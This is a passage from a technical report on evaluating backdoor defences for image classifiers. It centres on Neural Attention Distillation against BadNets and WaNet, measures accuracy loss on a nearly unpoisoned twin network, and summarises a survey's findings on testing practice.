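Never-poisoned networks are also useful for measuring the side effects of purification. For NAD against BadNets, Zhu and colleagues measured a fall in ASR from 93.79% to 1.96%, and *TARE* reports an average accuracy loss of 2.10 points in separate runs with the same benchmark settings. Together, these give a high score on Wu and colleagues' defence effectiveness rating:

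DER = (0.9183 − 0.0210 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.95.

Wu and colleagues also define a version that uses the rise in robust accuracy instead of the fall in ASR, so changing one wrong label to another does not improve the score.

Neither rating shows whether the accuracy loss comes from removing the backdoor or from what NAD does to any network. *TARE* separates the two by training a twin of the backdoored network with the same recipe and random seed, but with at most ten poisoned images out of 50,000, because the benchmark's code does not accept a poisoning rate of zero. The twin goes through the same defence, and its accuracy loss is called the "tare", after the weight of an empty container.

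For NAD against BadNets, the averages over eleven runs work out as follows, in per cent:

| Network | ACC before NAD | ACC after NAD | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned with BadNets | 91.65 | 89.55 | 2.10 |
| Twin | 93.71 | 93.38 | 0.33 |

NAD therefore lowers accuracy very little when there is no backdoor, which matters to a defender who does not know whether the network has one. The other 1.77 points are lost only when the network is poisoned. *TARE* does not attribute that loss to removing the backdoor, because the poisoned network also starts 2.06 points lower, and that alone could change how it responds to further training.

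Whether a defence raises or lowers accuracy can depend on how accurate the network was beforehand. In the WaNet experiments, NAD raised the twin's accuracy by 1.85 points, but the networks had not finished training. The benchmark trains them for 100 epochs and schedules the first cut in the learning rate for epoch 100, so the cut never takes effect. With a normal schedule, the twin's accuracy before any defence rose from 91.50% to 94.18%, and the average effect of plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD on it changed from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78.

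This problem does not show up in DER, which counts any gain in accuracy as zero. A reader who sees only the WaNet results could conclude that NAD removes backdoors without reducing accuracy, even though part of the apparent benefit comes from ordinary training.

### What a survey of 183 papers found about testing

Few papers report how a defence affects a network without a backdoor, according to the 2025 survey by Abad and colleagues. Only about 58% of the defences in the survey were tested against an attacker who knew how they worked, and about 5% of the papers reported running time.

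In their survey, Abad and colleagues also criticise how papers choose settings. Most papers find good values by experiment, such as a β tuned separately for each attack, but do not explain how to choose them when the attack is unknown. For their own comparison, Abad and colleagues ran each defence with its default settings, which they acknowledge probably underestimates some of the methods.

NAD was among the defences they reran, and it did comparatively well on CIFAR-100. These are averages over several attacks and architectures, in per cent:

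| Poisoning rate | ASR after NAD | ACC after NAD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.6 | 68.3 |
| 0.5% | 32.0 | 65.1 |
| 1% | 33.2 | 64.5 |
| 5% | 20.5 | 61.8 |
| 20% | 25.0 | 62.1 |

An ASR of 20% to 33% is far above the single-digit rates reported in many CIFAR-10 papers, yet the survey ranks NAD as the best overall defence on this dataset. The averages hide large differences between attacks. NAD reduced the ASR of some simple triggers to 1% or less, while Narcissus, a clean-label attack, largely survived.

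Narcissus alters only images of the target class, and a whole class of CIFAR-100 is only 1% of the data, so the averages at 5% and 20% poisoning appear to leave out one of the hardest attacks. The fall in the average between 1% and 5% is therefore weak evidence that heavier poisoning helps the defender.

On ImageNet-1K, NAD severely reduced clean accuracy on every architecture, so a low ASR is weak evidence that it removed the backdoor. The default β may be part of the cause, since suitable values vary so much between networks. A test with β chosen on clean ImageNet images would show whether NAD itself fails at this scale or only its usual settings do.
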